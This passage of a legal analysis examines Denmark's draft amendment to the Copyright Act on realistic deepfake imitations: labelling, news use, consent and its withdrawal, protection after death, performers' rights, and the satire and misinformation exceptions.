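If the test is confusion, a clear label stating that a video is AI-made should make a difference. In the general notes to its July 2025 draft, the ministry wrote that an imitation explicitly presented as digitally generated would not create enough risk of confusion to be covered. In the notes on section 73a, it took as its very clear starting point that a clearly labelled imitation creates no risk of confusion. It was more cautious about performers, writing only that a label would presumably lower the risk.

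The Rights Alliance worried in the consultation that a label might remove protection, and the July text justified that concern. If the sender of the altered photograph of Marie Watson had posted it openly with the words "made with AI" underneath, nobody would have been deceived, but the picture would have been just as humiliating. Under the July notes she would probably have had no claim under section 73a, although section 264 e of the Criminal Code could still have applied. The confusion test makes protection depend on what the audience believes, even though a consent rule is meant to protect the person in the picture.

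Labels do not reliably protect a reputation either. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a fake could influence even viewers who believed the warning. A fake can therefore damage someone's reputation without confusing viewers in the ministry's sense.

There is a serious argument against fully covering labelled imitations. The bill restricts speech, which the European Convention on Human Rights allows only where necessary. In the July 2025 draft, the ministry defended the ban as no wider than necessary, partly because it covers only imitations that carry a risk of confusion. If labelled imitations were fully covered, the ministry would lose part of that defence, and the satire exception would have to protect many more harmless videos.

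The notified draft looks like an attempt at a compromise. In the notes on section 73a, the ministry now assumes only that a clear label lowers the risk of confusion, as it had already written about performers. A court could then find that a faint caption at the end of a video was not enough. But the ministry did not make the change consistently, and anyone sued over a labelled deepfake would quote two other passages. The general notes still contain a sentence under which an imitation openly presented as one does not "immediately" create enough confusion to be covered. In the passage on satire, the ministry still assumes that clearly marked imitations endanger nobody's rights and therefore fall outside the protection.

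The European Commission was not satisfied with the notified draft on this point. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires those who use an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. According to COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the Commission pointed out that this label could remove the confusion on which the Danish protection depends. The person imitated might then have no protection because the deepfake's maker had obeyed EU law. The ministry had already softened its wording when the Commission made this comment, so the softer version evidently did not solve the problem.

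The notes also give no guidance on how large a label must be or how long it must stay on screen. The AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, but a mark that only software can detect should not affect whether a viewer is confused. A visible label can disappear when somebody crops or re-records the video. Because section 73a applies to sharing, a person who reposts the video without the label could infringe that section even if the first poster did not.

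### News reports about deepfakes

Danish Media, the trade association for Danish news publishers, was concerned about lawful editorial use. Section 73a of the July draft had no exception for news. A broadcaster reporting on a fake speech by the prime minister would have had to label the clip clearly or invoke freedom of expression to show it. The performers' protection already incorporated the Copyright Act's rules on news coverage, so the press would have had a firmer right to show a fake song than a fake speech.

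The notified draft closes this gap with a new subsection, 73a(4). It permits sharing without consent in accordance with sections 23(2) and 25 of the Copyright Act, which allow the media to reproduce works in coverage of current events. The ministry requires that the imitation already be available, that its use follow good practice and go no further than is necessary to inform the public, and that it be a natural and necessary part of the coverage. An editor may not use it merely to illustrate a story or to entertain.

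Under these conditions the broadcaster can show the fake speech. It cannot rely on the subsection to make its own lifelike reconstruction of what ministers said behind closed doors, because that would be a new imitation. The subsection also may not cover a documentary that returns to the fake speech ten years later, because the speech would no longer be a current event. It does not help the editor who retouches an ordinary portrait either, whose position still depends on whether the result counts as an imitation.

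Kulturministeriet said in its consultation letter that it would publish the submissions after the bill had been tabled. The changes on labels and news reporting match what the Rights Alliance and Danish Media had asked about, but the ministry does not attribute them to either organisation in its notes on section 73a. It is unconfirmed whether the tabled bill keeps both changes. The wording on labels matters most to people in Watson's position, because it could determine whether a platform has to act on their report or can cite the caption as a reason not to.

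## Sharing, consent and the extra right for performers

The bill restricts sharing deepfakes but not making them. Kulturministeriet had already presented the June 2025 agreement as a safeguard against sharing, and it put the same limit in sections 73a and 65a. Neither section therefore covers someone who clones a neighbour's voice at home and keeps the file, although section 264 e of the Criminal Code already punishes making some sexual fakes. In the notes to the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the ministry explains that the harm done by publication, not production alone, justifies the protection. Offering a voice-cloning tool would apparently not in itself infringe the rule, because the tool is not an imitation of anyone.

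Most of the detailed rules on consent and contracts also come from the notes to the notified draft. It is unconfirmed whether the tabled bill keeps them unchanged.

### Where private sharing ends

The ministry takes the meaning of "making available to the public" from section 2(3) and (4) of the Copyright Act. Under those rules, people make a work available when they distribute copies to the public, or exhibit or perform it in public. Posting it online also counts, because anyone can then open it at a time and place they choose. As an example of private sharing, the ministry says a host may show guests at a party a lifelike fake of a friend.

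The host's employer has less freedom, because under section 2(4) a performance for a large group at a business counts as public even if the gathering would otherwise be private. If the employer showed the same video to 300 employees at its Christmas lunch, it would probably need the friend's consent.

The notes do not mention closed online groups. In copyright cases, the EU Court of Justice takes "the public" to mean an indeterminate and fairly large number of people. A family chat with eight members clearly does not meet that definition, while a Facebook group with 5,000 members that admits anyone who asks should count as public whatever its settings. A chat for the 24 pupils in a school class is harder to classify. If a pupil posts a fake nude picture of a classmate there, section 73a may not apply, even though everyone she meets at school that day may have seen it. She would have a better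 chance under section 264 e. Section 73a is built around open platforms and does not suit messaging apps well, because the pupils may each forward the picture to a few friends, and it can then reach hundreds of people without any single pupil having addressed the public.

### Reposting and careless sharing

Neither draft has an express rule on reposting, but section 73a forbids making an imitation available and does not limit the ban to the first person who does so. The news exception in section 73a(4) supports this reading, because it allows the media to show imitations that somebody else has already made available. The media would not need that exception if anyone could republish them. A person who downloads the fake video of the schoolteacher and uploads it to another account therefore commits a separate infringement. The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of photographs in 2018,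 when it held that a school needed permission to upload a picture that was already freely available on another website.

The law is less clear on sharing a link, because the person who shares it uploads nothing. In 2016 the same court held that people who link to copyright works posted without permission are liable if they knew or should have known that the posting was unlawful. It presumes they knew if they link for profit. Danish courts might apply that test to section 73a, but EU copyright law does not require them to, and a test based on knowledge fits poorly with a section that requires no intent.

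Section 73a also covers careless sharing, so a local newspaper that mistakes the fake video of the schoolteacher for a genuine one and puts it on its website has broken the rule, and its good faith is no defence. The news exception would probably not help, since it is meant for editors who knowingly report on a fake. The teacher can demand that the newspaper take the video down, but it may not owe her compensation, which normally depends on fault.

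This division is reasonable because a newspaper that makes an honest mistake has to take down the video but does not necessarily owe damages. In *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* (2025), the news publishers' trade association, Danske Medier, acknowledged the considerations behind both new sections and did not reject the underlying idea.

### Giving and proving consent

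Section 73a requires consent to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The wording closely follows the definition of consent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Silence is not enough, and a vague clause deep in an app's terms of use would probably not count as specific or informed consent.

The ministry does not require a written agreement, so spoken consent can be valid. But whoever shares the imitation must prove that the person imitated consented, which gives publishers a reason to get consent in writing. This rule also helps the person imitated, who would otherwise have to show that they never consented.

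The ministry adds that people can transfer the consent, and the right to use the imitation later, by agreement. An advertising agency could thus obtain a model's consent and pass it on to a client. If the agency can sell to anyone, this is hard to reconcile with the requirement that consent be specific. A model who agreed to appear in a shampoo advertisement has not agreed to appear in an election broadcast, so the sensible reading is that the buyer gets only the permission the model gave.

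The notes have no rule on children. Parents would presumably consent for a young child under the ordinary custody rules, which would create a conflict of interest when the parents themselves want to post the imitation.

### When the person withdraws

A person can withdraw consent at any time and in any form. Withdrawal affects only future publication, so whatever the publisher shared while the consent was in force remains lawful.

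According to the ministry, a person can also withdraw consent given as part of a contract, but general contract law then governs the withdrawal, which does not by itself end or void the contract.

Suppose a supermarket chain pays a woman who records railway station announcements 200,000 kroner in March 2027 for the right to use a clone of her voice in its advertisements for two years. After eight months, she is tired of hearing herself in the advertisements and sends the chain a text message withdrawing her consent.

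The text message is enough. She has no claim over the advertisements the chain broadcast in those eight months, but the chain needs her consent for the next broadcast, even of an old recording, because every broadcast is a new performance to the public. If it broadcasts without her consent, it infringes section 73a.

Her withdrawal still breaks the contract, which remains in force. The chain has had only one third of the period it paid for, so it could reasonably ask for about 133,000 kroner back, and perhaps for the cost of making new advertisements. If the chain had broken the contract first, for example by using the clone in a political campaign, she might be able to leave under contract law without paying anything.

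The better reading is that the woman can stop the use of her voice but may have to pay for doing so. The chain's lawyers would probably argue that if withdrawal is subject to contract law, someone who has promised two years cannot withdraw after eight months. That would largely contradict the ministry's statement that people can withdraw consent given in a contract. The ministry also explained that the contract survives a withdrawal, which would have been pointless if the withdrawal had no effect.

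Advertisements already on the chain's YouTube channel are the hardest part of the case. The chain can say that it published them in the spring and that withdrawal affects only future publication. The woman can answer that the videos are still available to the public every day, and that section 73a forbids this. The notes support the chain's reading, although the wording of the section supports hers. If a court sided with the chain, her voice could stay in the advertisements for as long as the chain kept them online, and her right of withdrawal would have little effect. The two sides would do well to agree at the start how quickly the chain must take down old advertisements if she withdraws consent, and how much of the fee she must repay.

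### Contracts from before the law

The July 2025 draft, titled *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act* in its unofficial English translation, had no transitional rule for contracts. The ministry added a rule to the notified draft that applies the new protections to agreements concluded after the law takes effect. It wanted to avoid interfering with existing agreements. If the parties extend an existing agreement after that date, the new rules apply to it.

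According to the ministry's explanation, the provision protects existing agreements and does not help a person who posts an imitation without one. The schoolteacher is therefore still protected despite having no agreement with the stranger, although the provision's wording alone might suggest that it covers only people with a contract. The provision also does not excuse someone who posted a deepfake before the law took effect and leaves it online afterwards, although the notes do not discuss that case.

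An actor who signed a contract in 2024 that expressly allowed a studio to clone his voice would remain bound by it, and could not use the new right of withdrawal until the parties renewed the contract. Many older contracts will be less clear. They may give the studio all rights in the actor's recordings without mentioning cloning, often because nobody had thought of it. The studio will argue that the transitional rule covers the whole agreement. The actor has the stronger argument, because the rule is meant to leave existing agreements undisturbed, and a ban on cloning does not disturb an agreement that never permitted it.

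The rule also gives companies a reason to sign long contracts before the law takes effect. The bill has missed two starting dates, so companies have had more time to sign them than the ministry planned.

### Foreigners and the dead

Section 86a extends the general protection to all natural persons, including foreign nationals with no connection to the EU. The law would not apply in the Faroe Islands or Greenland, although a royal decree could extend it to Greenland. A politician from Nuuk could therefore use the law to object to a deepfake shared in Denmark, but not to one shared in Greenland.

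Both protections last until 50 years after the year of the person's death, as the European Parliamentary Research Service noted. If someone dies in March 2030, they last through 2080. Neither draft limits them to people who die after the law takes effect. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the protections would apparently cover everyone who died in 1977 or later. They would cover the comedian Dirch Passer, who died in 1980, until the end of 2030, but not the physicist Niels Bohr, who died in 1962.

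The ministry wants to protect the dead because relatives may find a lifelike imitation offensive, especially soon after the death, and because imitations of dead people can spread political misinformation or distort a country's history. The ministry rejected permanent protection because it would restrict expression too much.

It is much less clear who can consent to an imitation of someone who has died. Section 73a requires the consent of the person imitated. It does not refer to the Copyright Act's rules on inheritance, and the notes do not name anyone who could consent on behalf of the deceased. For performers, section 65a(3) does refer to those rules, so the heirs take over the right.

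On a strict reading, nobody could consent on a dead person's behalf. A widow who posts a lifelike AI video of her late husband on an open Facebook page would break the law unless he had agreed to it while he was alive or an exception applied. She could still show it at a private gathering. Section 65a gives this reading some support because it brings in the inheritance rules, which suggests the ministry would have done the same here if it had wanted them to apply. But the ministry justifies the term of protection partly by the feelings of the surviving relatives, and it would be strange to protect their feelings and then give them no say. A court would probably let the closest relatives both consent and object. It would then have to decide what happens if the widow wants to share the video and the children object.

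The length of the term is also open to objection. Section 267 of the Criminal Code, on defamation, generally stops applying 20 years after a person's death, except in the more serious cases under section 268. Thirty years after a politician's death, a writer could therefore publish many insulting falsehoods about him without breaking that section. A film-maker would still need consent for a respectful and accurate reconstruction of one of his speeches, since such a documentary is neither satire nor current news. The film-maker might also have to trace relatives who do not know they hold this right.

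The ministry's argument about history is the weakest of its reasons. A false film about the politician misleads viewers as much in the 51st year after his death as in the 50th, and under a consent rule relatives can still approve one that flatters him. The argument about relatives is better, because 50 years roughly covers the remaining lives of the people who knew him best.

### Performers and variety artists

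Section 65a protects a performer's voice or face only indirectly, as part of a performance. The ministry's examples include a cloned version of an author reading from a book. An actor shown talking about family life in a fake television interview has to rely on section 73a instead, because the actor appears as a private person and not as a performer.

A singer does not have to identify one concert or recording that the clone copies. The ministry recognises that people usually make such imitations from many performances given over a long period. This is one of its reasons for counting the 50 years of protection from the performer's death. Protection for an ordinary recording runs from the performance or first publication, but a clone often has no single performance to count from.

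The bill would also extend performers' rights to variety artists, such as acrobats and magicians, whom Danish law has so far left out. The July 2025 draft that Folketinget published uses the word "artister" for this group. The official English translation of the notified draft uses "artists", while the unofficial translation of the July draft uses "performers" and reserves "performing artists" for the people who already have rights.

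Existing section 65 protects only performances of literary or artistic works. An actor who plays Hamlet performs a work, but a juggler usually does not. According to the notes to a 1960 bill, acrobats, magicians and impersonators cannot normally rely on the provision. A 1961 parliamentary report explains that lawmakers left variety artists out because the group was hard to define. The Rome Convention of 1961, an international treaty on performers' rights, allows states to extend protection to them. The ministry chose to add variety artists as a separate group because international treaties define a "performer" as someone who performs a work or folklore.

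Artistic performance is still hard to define. The ministry would consider whether the artist has planned and rehearsed the act and whether it has an aesthetic or other artistic character. The right does not cover sport that shows only technical skill, endurance or tactics, or sporting competitions staged for an audience. A figure skater would presumably have no such right in a championship routine, but might have one in the same routine performed in an ice show.

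The extension matters to singers as well as jugglers. It is unclear whether a song written by an AI system counts as a work, and if it does not, its singer may have no rights as a performer. Under the amended rules, the singer could claim protection for the artistic performance itself. Without this change, the maker of a track that clones a singer's voice might argue that section 65a does not apply because the singer is not performing a work.

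Besides protection against deepfakes, the extension would give variety artists the ordinary rights under section 65 over recordings of their real performances. A broadcaster that wanted to film a magician's act, for example, would need the magician's consent.

### How the two protections differ

The table compares the two protections in *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

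| | General protection (section 73a) | Performers' protection (section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| What is imitated | Appearance, voice, movements and similar physical traits | A performance of a work, or a variety artist's artistic performance |
| Who qualifies | Every natural person | Performers and variety artists who are citizens or residents of an EEA country |
| Consent | Specific and informed; can be withdrawn at any time | Existing practice in copyright |
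| Exceptions | Satire and criticism, with limits; news coverage | Many of copyright's exceptions, including parody, quotation and news coverage |
| Collective licensing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Transfer by contract | Possible, but without detailed rules | The Copyright Act's rules on transfer |
| After death | No rule on who decides | The heirs take over |

A critic making a video about AI music could include a few seconds of a fake song under copyright's quotation rule, within the limits of good practice. Section 73a has no quotation rule, so the critic would need another ground to include a few seconds of a fake interview with the same singer.

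Section 68 of the Copyright Act lets radio stations play published sound recordings without asking the performers, and the ministry would extend this exception to recordings that contain imitations. The exception does not cover streaming services where listeners choose what to hear and when. The ministry presumably means clone tracks released with the singer's permission, but the notes do not say so. If the exception also covered unauthorised tracks, radio stations could play songs that section 65a is supposed to stop.

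The two sections differ more on collective licensing. Under Danish law's extended collective licences, an organisation that represents a substantial share of the rightholders in a field can make an agreement that also covers non-members. The ministry wants to allow this for section 65a because it expects mass use of imitated performances and thinks asking every performer individually would be disproportionately difficult. It refuses to allow such licences for section 73a because a person's characteristics are so closely linked to their personality. This distinction is a little uncomfortable because a cloned performance usually contains the singer's voice too. A singer who belongs to no organisation could find that one has licensed imitations of her singing, although under the general form of the system she could prohibit the use.

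Performers get more help with individual contracts. The Copyright Act's rules on changing a work and reselling the rights would also apply to licences under section 65a. A performer paid in royalties has a right to an annual settlement. The ministry also applies section 3 of the act, which gives authors a right to be named and to object to degrading uses of their works. The notes on section 73a contain no similar rules for ordinary people who license their voices, who have the right of withdrawal instead.

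Performers may not have that right. The ministry writes that consent under section 65a follows existing practice in copyright, which does not generally let people withdraw a permission whenever they like. It also describes section 73a as covering imitations that fall outside section 65a. If both statements are taken literally, the woman who records railway announcements could withdraw permission to use her cloned voice, but a singer who had licensed a cloned performance could not. The extra right would then leave the singer worse off. However, the ministry says elsewhere in the notes that section 73a covers all natural persons, and nothing in the section excludes performers. A court could therefore apply both protections to the same recording, which would be more sensible.

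### One singer, several imitations

Someone could use AI to make a new song that sounds exactly like a Danish singer, including her husky voice and her habit of coming in slightly late on every line, and upload it to a streaming service. Listeners could easily take it for a real recording of her. The ministry had this kind of track in mind when it drafted section 65a, so she can object to it.

The same person then makes her cloned voice recommend a bank in an ordinary speaking tone. The voice is still hers, but there is no song and probably no artistic performance, so section 73a applies. If a short jingle follows, section 65a may cover it as well.

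Next, the producer keeps the late phrasing but gives the song to an artificial voice that sounds nothing like her. A way of phrasing is not a physical characteristic, so section 73a does not protect it. Section 65a protects her performances, including her phrasing, but only against imitations that people could confuse with a real performance of hers. She has no claim if listeners merely think the new voice has learned from her, but she might have one if her phrasing is so distinctive that they believe she is singing with an electronic effect on her voice. The copied style would have to cause the confusion by itself, which will be rare.

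A performer would have the strongest case against a video in which a lifelike digital double performs her stage show, because the video copies her face, movements and performance at once. A tribute singer who performs the same show live needs no permission under either section.

If the singer had been an American living in Nashville, section 65a would not have protected her, because she would be neither a citizen nor a resident of an EEA country. She could still have used section 73a against the fake bank advertisement. It is less clear whether she could have used it against the fake song, which copies her voice but is also the kind of imitation that the ministry assigned to section 65a. The better reading is that section 73a covers the song, because section 86a extends that protection to foreigners without an exception for singers.

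## Satire, criticism of power and the misinformation exception

Under section 73a(2) of the July 2025 draft that Folketinget published, the ban on realistic imitations of people without their consent does not cover imitations that are mainly expressions of caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power, social criticism and the like ("karikatur, satire, parodi, pastiche, magtkritik, samfundskritik o.l."). The ban still applies if the imitation is misinformation that may, in the specific case, seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests ("misinformation, som konkret kan medføre alvorlig fare for andres rettigheder eller væsentlige interesser").

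The version that Denmark notified to the European Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, contains the same rule. The exact wording in the tabled bill is unconfirmed, but the exception that Euronews described in October 2026 follows the same pattern. Neither draft mentions danger to life or property in the section, but the ministry's notes give life, health, private life, reputation and property as examples of what misinformation might endanger. If the tabled bill moved these examples into the section, little would change unless it made them a complete list, which would exclude all other interests.

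### What the ministry means by satire

In the notes to the notified draft, the ministry describes the whole list, from caricature to social criticism, as a clear expression of humour, entertainment or ridicule. It mentions irony, sarcasm, obvious exaggeration and ambiguity as ways to achieve a comic effect.

The ministry's explanation suits parody better than criticism of power. Suppose a patients' association makes a lifelike video in which the health minister reads out the true waiting times for cancer treatment and apologises for them. The video criticises someone in power but isn't meant to be funny, so under that explanation it might fail the first step, even though the section lists criticism of power separately. A court should follow the section, because freedom of expression protects serious political criticism at least as strongly as jokes.

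The word "mainly" excludes imitations in which the satire is incidental, such as an advertisement for a betting site in which an AI replica of a footballer tells a joke.

To decide whether the satire is clear, a court may look at the graphic quality of the imitation and at the words, actions, objects, places and people in it. If a video has both pictures and sound, the ministry wants the satire to be clear from each of them. This is a demanding requirement, because much satire depends on the contrast between a sober picture and absurd words. For example, if a realistic imitation of the prime minister declares war on Sweden from an ordinary lectern, the video is absurd only with the sound on. A cautious satirist would have to add something to the picture, such as subtitles or an absurd flag.

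### When satire becomes misinformation

The ministry defines misinformation as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could harm or endanger other people's lives, reputations, health or property. Almost every satirical deepfake is untrue, so whether the second step applies depends mostly on the danger the deepfake poses. What the person sharing it knew is irrelevant, so someone who thought everyone would get the joke can still have shared misinformation.

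The notes give several examples:

- A lifelike imitation of the chief of police encourages people to take the law into their own hands.
- An imitation of a prominent politician or official accuses a specific person or group of a crime, and it is not clear that the video is a parody.
- An imitation of a well-known person urges people to make specific, significant financial transactions.

The ministry's approach to reputation is troubling. The ministry requires a risk of particularly significant damage, for example that the person imitated could lose a job or income, but it also mentions damage to that person's public image from a video that links them to unlawful or generally condemned acts. Satirists often make such links. A sketch in which the finance minister steals coins from a pensioner's purse links him to theft, and the maker has to rely on viewers seeing that it is a joke.

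How clear the satire is therefore matters at both steps. The ministry writes that the clearer it is, the more likely the exception is to apply, even if the video's message could be misinformation when taken alone.

The exception therefore makes a difference in rather few cases. Section 73a covers only imitations that people could take for real, so most videos that are obviously jokes fall outside the ban even without the exception. If the joke is not obvious, the video may fail the first step. The exception matters mainly for videos that look genuine at first but whose content or setting then reveals the joke, and perhaps for those that fool some viewers about something harmless.

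Section 264 e, the criminal rule on identity abuse, punishes only improper manipulation. According to the lawmakers' notes, parody and satire may fall outside it, with more latitude for using well-known people. The rule has no separate clause on misinformation. Section 73a could therefore forbid a satirical video that is not a crime, but the consequences for the person who shared it would be milder than for a crime.

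### The parody rule in section 24b

Section 24b of Danish copyright law, which the Folketing added in June 2024, already allows people to use works for parody, caricature and pastiche. When applying this exception, EU law requires a court to consider whether the use unreasonably harms the rightholder's legitimate interests. According to the notes, a parody might do so if, for example, it places the work in a pornographic context or links its author to racially discriminatory messages.

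The second example resembles *Deckmyn*, a 2014 EU Court of Justice case about a Belgian political party's version of a comic book cover. The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work but be noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. The requirement of a noticeable difference is hard to apply to realistic imitations, which the bill regulates because people may not notice a difference. This may be one reason section 73a has a separate exception.

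Section 24b would apply to imitations of performances under section 65a, and section 73a(2) to imitations of a person's characteristics. If a comedian cloned a singer's voice to perform a song praising parking fines, a court would ask under section 24b whether the parody unreasonably harms the singer. If section 73a also applies, because the clone copies her voice, the court would also ask whether the song is misinformation that seriously endangers her or somebody else, and the comedian would have to pass both tests.

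The Danish Supreme Court has previously put freedom of expression ahead of a copyright claim. According to The IPKat, it ruled that a major newspaper did not infringe copyright by publishing a photograph of the Little Mermaid sculpture in a face mask during the Covid pandemic. The ruling is encouraging for satirists but offers little guidance on deepfakes, because nobody could have mistaken the photograph for a statement by a real person.

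### Freedom of expression under Article 10

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict expression only if the restriction is set out in law, serves one of the aims listed in the article and is necessary in a democratic society. The ministry accepts that sharing an imitation can be a form of expression. In their June 2025 agreement, which Kulturministeriet published, the parties promised that people could still share satirical depictions "as we know them". That promise is narrow, because Danes have mostly known satire as drawings, revues and impressions, which section 73a would hardly affect.

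The ministry found no judgment of the European Court of Human Rights that deals directly with realistic digital imitations, so it relied on older cases about art and the press. It cites *Müller and Others v. Switzerland* (1988) and *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999) for the principle that Article 10 protects artistic expression, and *Müller* also for the protection of ideas that offend or disturb. That protection has limits, and the artist in *Müller* lost his case over sexually explicit paintings. The ministry cites *De Haes and Gijsels v. Belgium* (1997) for the principle that Article 10 protects the form of an expression as well as its content. This principle helps a satirist whose opponents argue that a cartoon would have made the same point as a digital imitation.

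The most useful case is *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). An artists' association had exhibited a painting of public figures in sexual positions, with painted bodies and heads taken from newspaper photographs. A former politician shown in the painting persuaded the Austrian courts to ban its exhibition. The European Court of Human Rights found that the ban violated Article 10. The ministry cites the case to show that people in certain offices must tolerate more criticism than others. It reads the case law as requiring politicians to tolerate the most, civil servants less, and private individuals the least.

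This case is the closest in the notes to a deepfake, since the artist had put photographic faces on invented bodies. But the court relied partly on the fact that the painting obviously did not claim to depict reality, which gives the ministry an argument against satirists. Satirists can rely on the judgment when a video is obviously unreal, but not with much confidence when it fools half its audience.

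The ministry argues that the ban is no wider than necessary because it covers only confusing imitations and makes an exception for satire. It adds that one person can now make a convincing imitation quickly, and that the Danish public has very little experience with this form of expression, so the potential for harm is large. The point about inexperience is weaker than the others, because inexperience is a reason to expect some harm but also means that the ministry has little evidence of how much. The lack of criminal penalties in section 73a supports the ministry's case better, because a court is more likely to accept a mild restriction than a prison sentence.

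Under Strasbourg case law, the requirement that the law provide for a restriction means that the law's wording must be precise enough for people to foresee, if necessary with legal advice, what they may and may not do. A satirist who cannot tell when a joke becomes misinformation could argue that section 73a(2) fails this test.

### Justitia's objection

In its response to the 2025 consultation, Justitia, a Danish rule-of-law think tank, criticised the second step. At the request of Katrine Daugaard, a member of the Folketing for Liberal Alliance, the Culture Committee put the criticism to the minister as question 29. According to the question, Justitia feared that the exception to the exception could make it unclear how people may use satire and criticism of power, especially because Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. Daugaard also asked how the government would prevent unintended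 consequences for freedom of expression and information.

The objection that unclear wording would suppress satire depends on three premises: the wording is unclear, platforms would remove videos when in doubt, and powerful people would use this to get rid of satire about themselves. These premises are not equally strong.

The first premise, that misinformation is undefined, is only partly true of the notified draft. The section does not define the word, but the notes do, and Danish courts will read the notes. The definition does not help much, because it covers anything untrue that could harm a reputation. A court must still decide how serious the danger has to be and how many viewers have to recognise the joke. A content moderator outside Denmark may never read the notes.

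The second premise is plausible because a platform that leaves unlawful content up risks a fine, as Stones Law noted. The duty to substantiate a report should discourage careless ones, but a politician can easily explain that a video is realistic, shows him and lacks his consent. He has no reason to add that it is satire, so the moderator has to work that out, perhaps without knowing Danish politics or the broadcast it mocks.

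Platforms do not always remove what people report, as the failed report about David Bateson's cloned voice showed. They also have a reason to keep popular videos, which bring in advertising money. But the Bateson case arose without a rule like section 73a, so it does not show what platforms will do once a complainant can cite one. The bill would probably increase wrongful removals, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

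The third premise is that the powerful would benefit. Most political satire is about powerful people, who often have staff to search for videos and report them. The ministry's list of dangers includes harm to reputation, which satire usually attacks. A court would have to consider that politicians must tolerate more criticism than others, but a moderator may decide in minutes without considering this. The third premise is therefore strong if the second one holds.

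Justitia's objection is a good argument for narrowing the second step, but not for rejecting the whole bill, since most deepfakes have nothing to do with satire. Lawmakers could, for example, remove politicians' reputations from the list of dangers, because criminal defamation law already protects politicians against serious false accusations.

### Leaving the line to the courts

Folketinget listed question 29 as unanswered when it published the question in October 2025, and no answer from the minister has been confirmed. Around that time, the Associated Press reported in The Denver Gazette that it was unclear how anyone would determine what counts as parody or satire.

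When Stampe tabled the bill a year later, she said that satire must remain legal but conceded that it would probably be hard to draw the line, according to B.T. In her view, the courts must decide whether something is satire or somebody is using satire as an excuse for something unlawful. Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026), which carries the same agency report, says she respects Denmark's "very strong tradition" of satire.

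This describes the law correctly, but only a court can give a binding answer. Danish judges have handled satire before, and the Little Mermaid ruling suggests they would take freedom of expression seriously.

Platforms decide first whether a video stays up, and often nobody takes the dispute to court afterwards. Suppose a comedian posts a lifelike video of a mayor the day before a town council vote. The mayor reports it, and the platform removes it that evening. The mayor then has no reason to sue. The comedian can contest the removal, but the vote will be over long before any judgment, and few comedians will pay a lawyer to defend a joke that is no longer topical.

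Courts are therefore more likely to hear cases in which the platform left the video up and the person imitated sued. A ruling that such a video was lawful could still help satirists by giving platforms a decision to follow, but these rulings would come slowly. Section 73a carries no penalty, so prosecutors would not bring test cases under it, and the notes will be the main guide until somebody sues. The minister's answer settles who makes the final decision on satire but does little about wrongful removals, which are the core of Justitia's objection.

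### The manipulated video of Stampe

Stampe's own experience is a good test of the exception. B.T. reported that someone turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She acknowledged that such a video might have the word "satire" at the end or appear on a satire page. She still found it very intrusive to see her face and body manipulated, and worried that at worst people could mistake the figure for her.

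She did not consent to the video, and it falls under section 73a(1) if it could pass for genuine footage. It then matters whether the video was mainly satire. Its appearance on a satire page is good evidence that it was, at least for people who saw it there. A word shown at the end is weaker evidence, because many viewers stop watching before then and people who hear only the sound never see it.

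The reports do not include what she seemed to say in the video, and the second step depends on it. The exception would probably protect the video if she seemed to say something silly about museum tickets, because nobody's rights would be in serious danger. It probably would not apply if she seemed to accuse a named museum director of theft and the joke was not clear.

It is fairly clear that her discomfort alone would not be enough, since a minister must tolerate more than a private person. So the bill may well permit the kind of video its sponsor uses to argue for it.

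She may have a better claim as the photographer than as the person in the video. She said she had taken the picture herself, and section 70 of the Copyright Act already gives photographers the exclusive right to their pictures. The video's maker would then need the parody exception in section 24b, or another defence, for using the photograph. A minister whose press officer had taken the picture would not have this claim.

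### The deepfake of Mette Frederiksen

The government's study of the 2024 European Parliament election found a deepfake of Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen that a Danish party had made and published openly. The video predates the bill, so section 73a would not apply to the original posting, but a party could easily make a similar one.

Such a video would probably be lawful if it carried a clear label and exaggerated the prime minister's policies, even if it was tasteless or unfair. Viewers would be less likely to mistake it for real footage, it would criticise the country's most powerful politician, and the ministry assumes that clearly marked imitations do not endanger other people's rights.

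If the party publishes a video openly on its own page but does not label the video itself, people who receive a copy elsewhere may not know who made it. Some campaign videos are also not mainly satire or criticism of power. If the cloned prime minister only urged people to vote for the party that made the video, the party would have to explain what it was criticising.

A voluntary agreement among the parties to label their deepfakes would reduce these problems, but it could not replace the test in section 73a(2). A party could break the agreement with a video that is still lawful satire, or comply by putting the label where nobody would look. The agreement also would not bind supporters who crop out the label and share the video. Each of them makes the video available again, and without the label the satire may no longer be clear.

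### A fake speech that viewers believe

Somebody might post a realistic, unlabelled fake speech in which the prime minister resigns, without her consent, and many people might believe it. Because nothing in the speech is humorous or critical, it falls outside the exception for satire and criticism, and it is unlawful even if it endangers nobody. The misinformation test matters only for imitations that would otherwise come within the exception.

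Now suppose that a comedian created the speech. In it, the prime minister announces in a serious tone that the state will take over every summer house in Denmark to store wind turbine blades. The speech has no label. Half the country laughs, but thousands of summer house owners believe it and call their lawyers.

The comedian will say the plan is absurd and the seriousness is part of the joke. The prime minister's lawyers will answer that the notes require a clear expression of humour, and that thousands of worried owners prove it was not clear. Neither the section nor the notes specify how many viewers must understand a joke. Irony often fools some people, so a few angry calls should not be enough to show that the humour was unclear, but a court would find it hard to ignore thousands.

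If the court accepts the speech as satire, it must next decide whether the speech is dangerous. The speech is untrue, but it does not urge anyone to sell a house, so it differs from the ministry's example, which involves significant financial transactions. The plan is unpopular, but it is not a crime or a generally condemned act, so the damage to the prime minister's reputation may not be serious enough. The comedian could therefore win at this step even though the speech deceived a large audience.

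The ministry lists protecting democracy among its reasons for the bill, but the examples in the notes on section 73a(2) do not include voters' interest in accurate information. The phrase "essential interests" is broad enough for a court to include it. The general notes also refer to the interests that can justify restrictions under Article 10, including public safety and the prevention of disorder. If the speech appeared the day before an election and announced that the vote had been postponed, a court would have good reason to find a serious danger to other people's rights, because some might lose their chance to vote.

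## Removal by platforms and compensation through the courts

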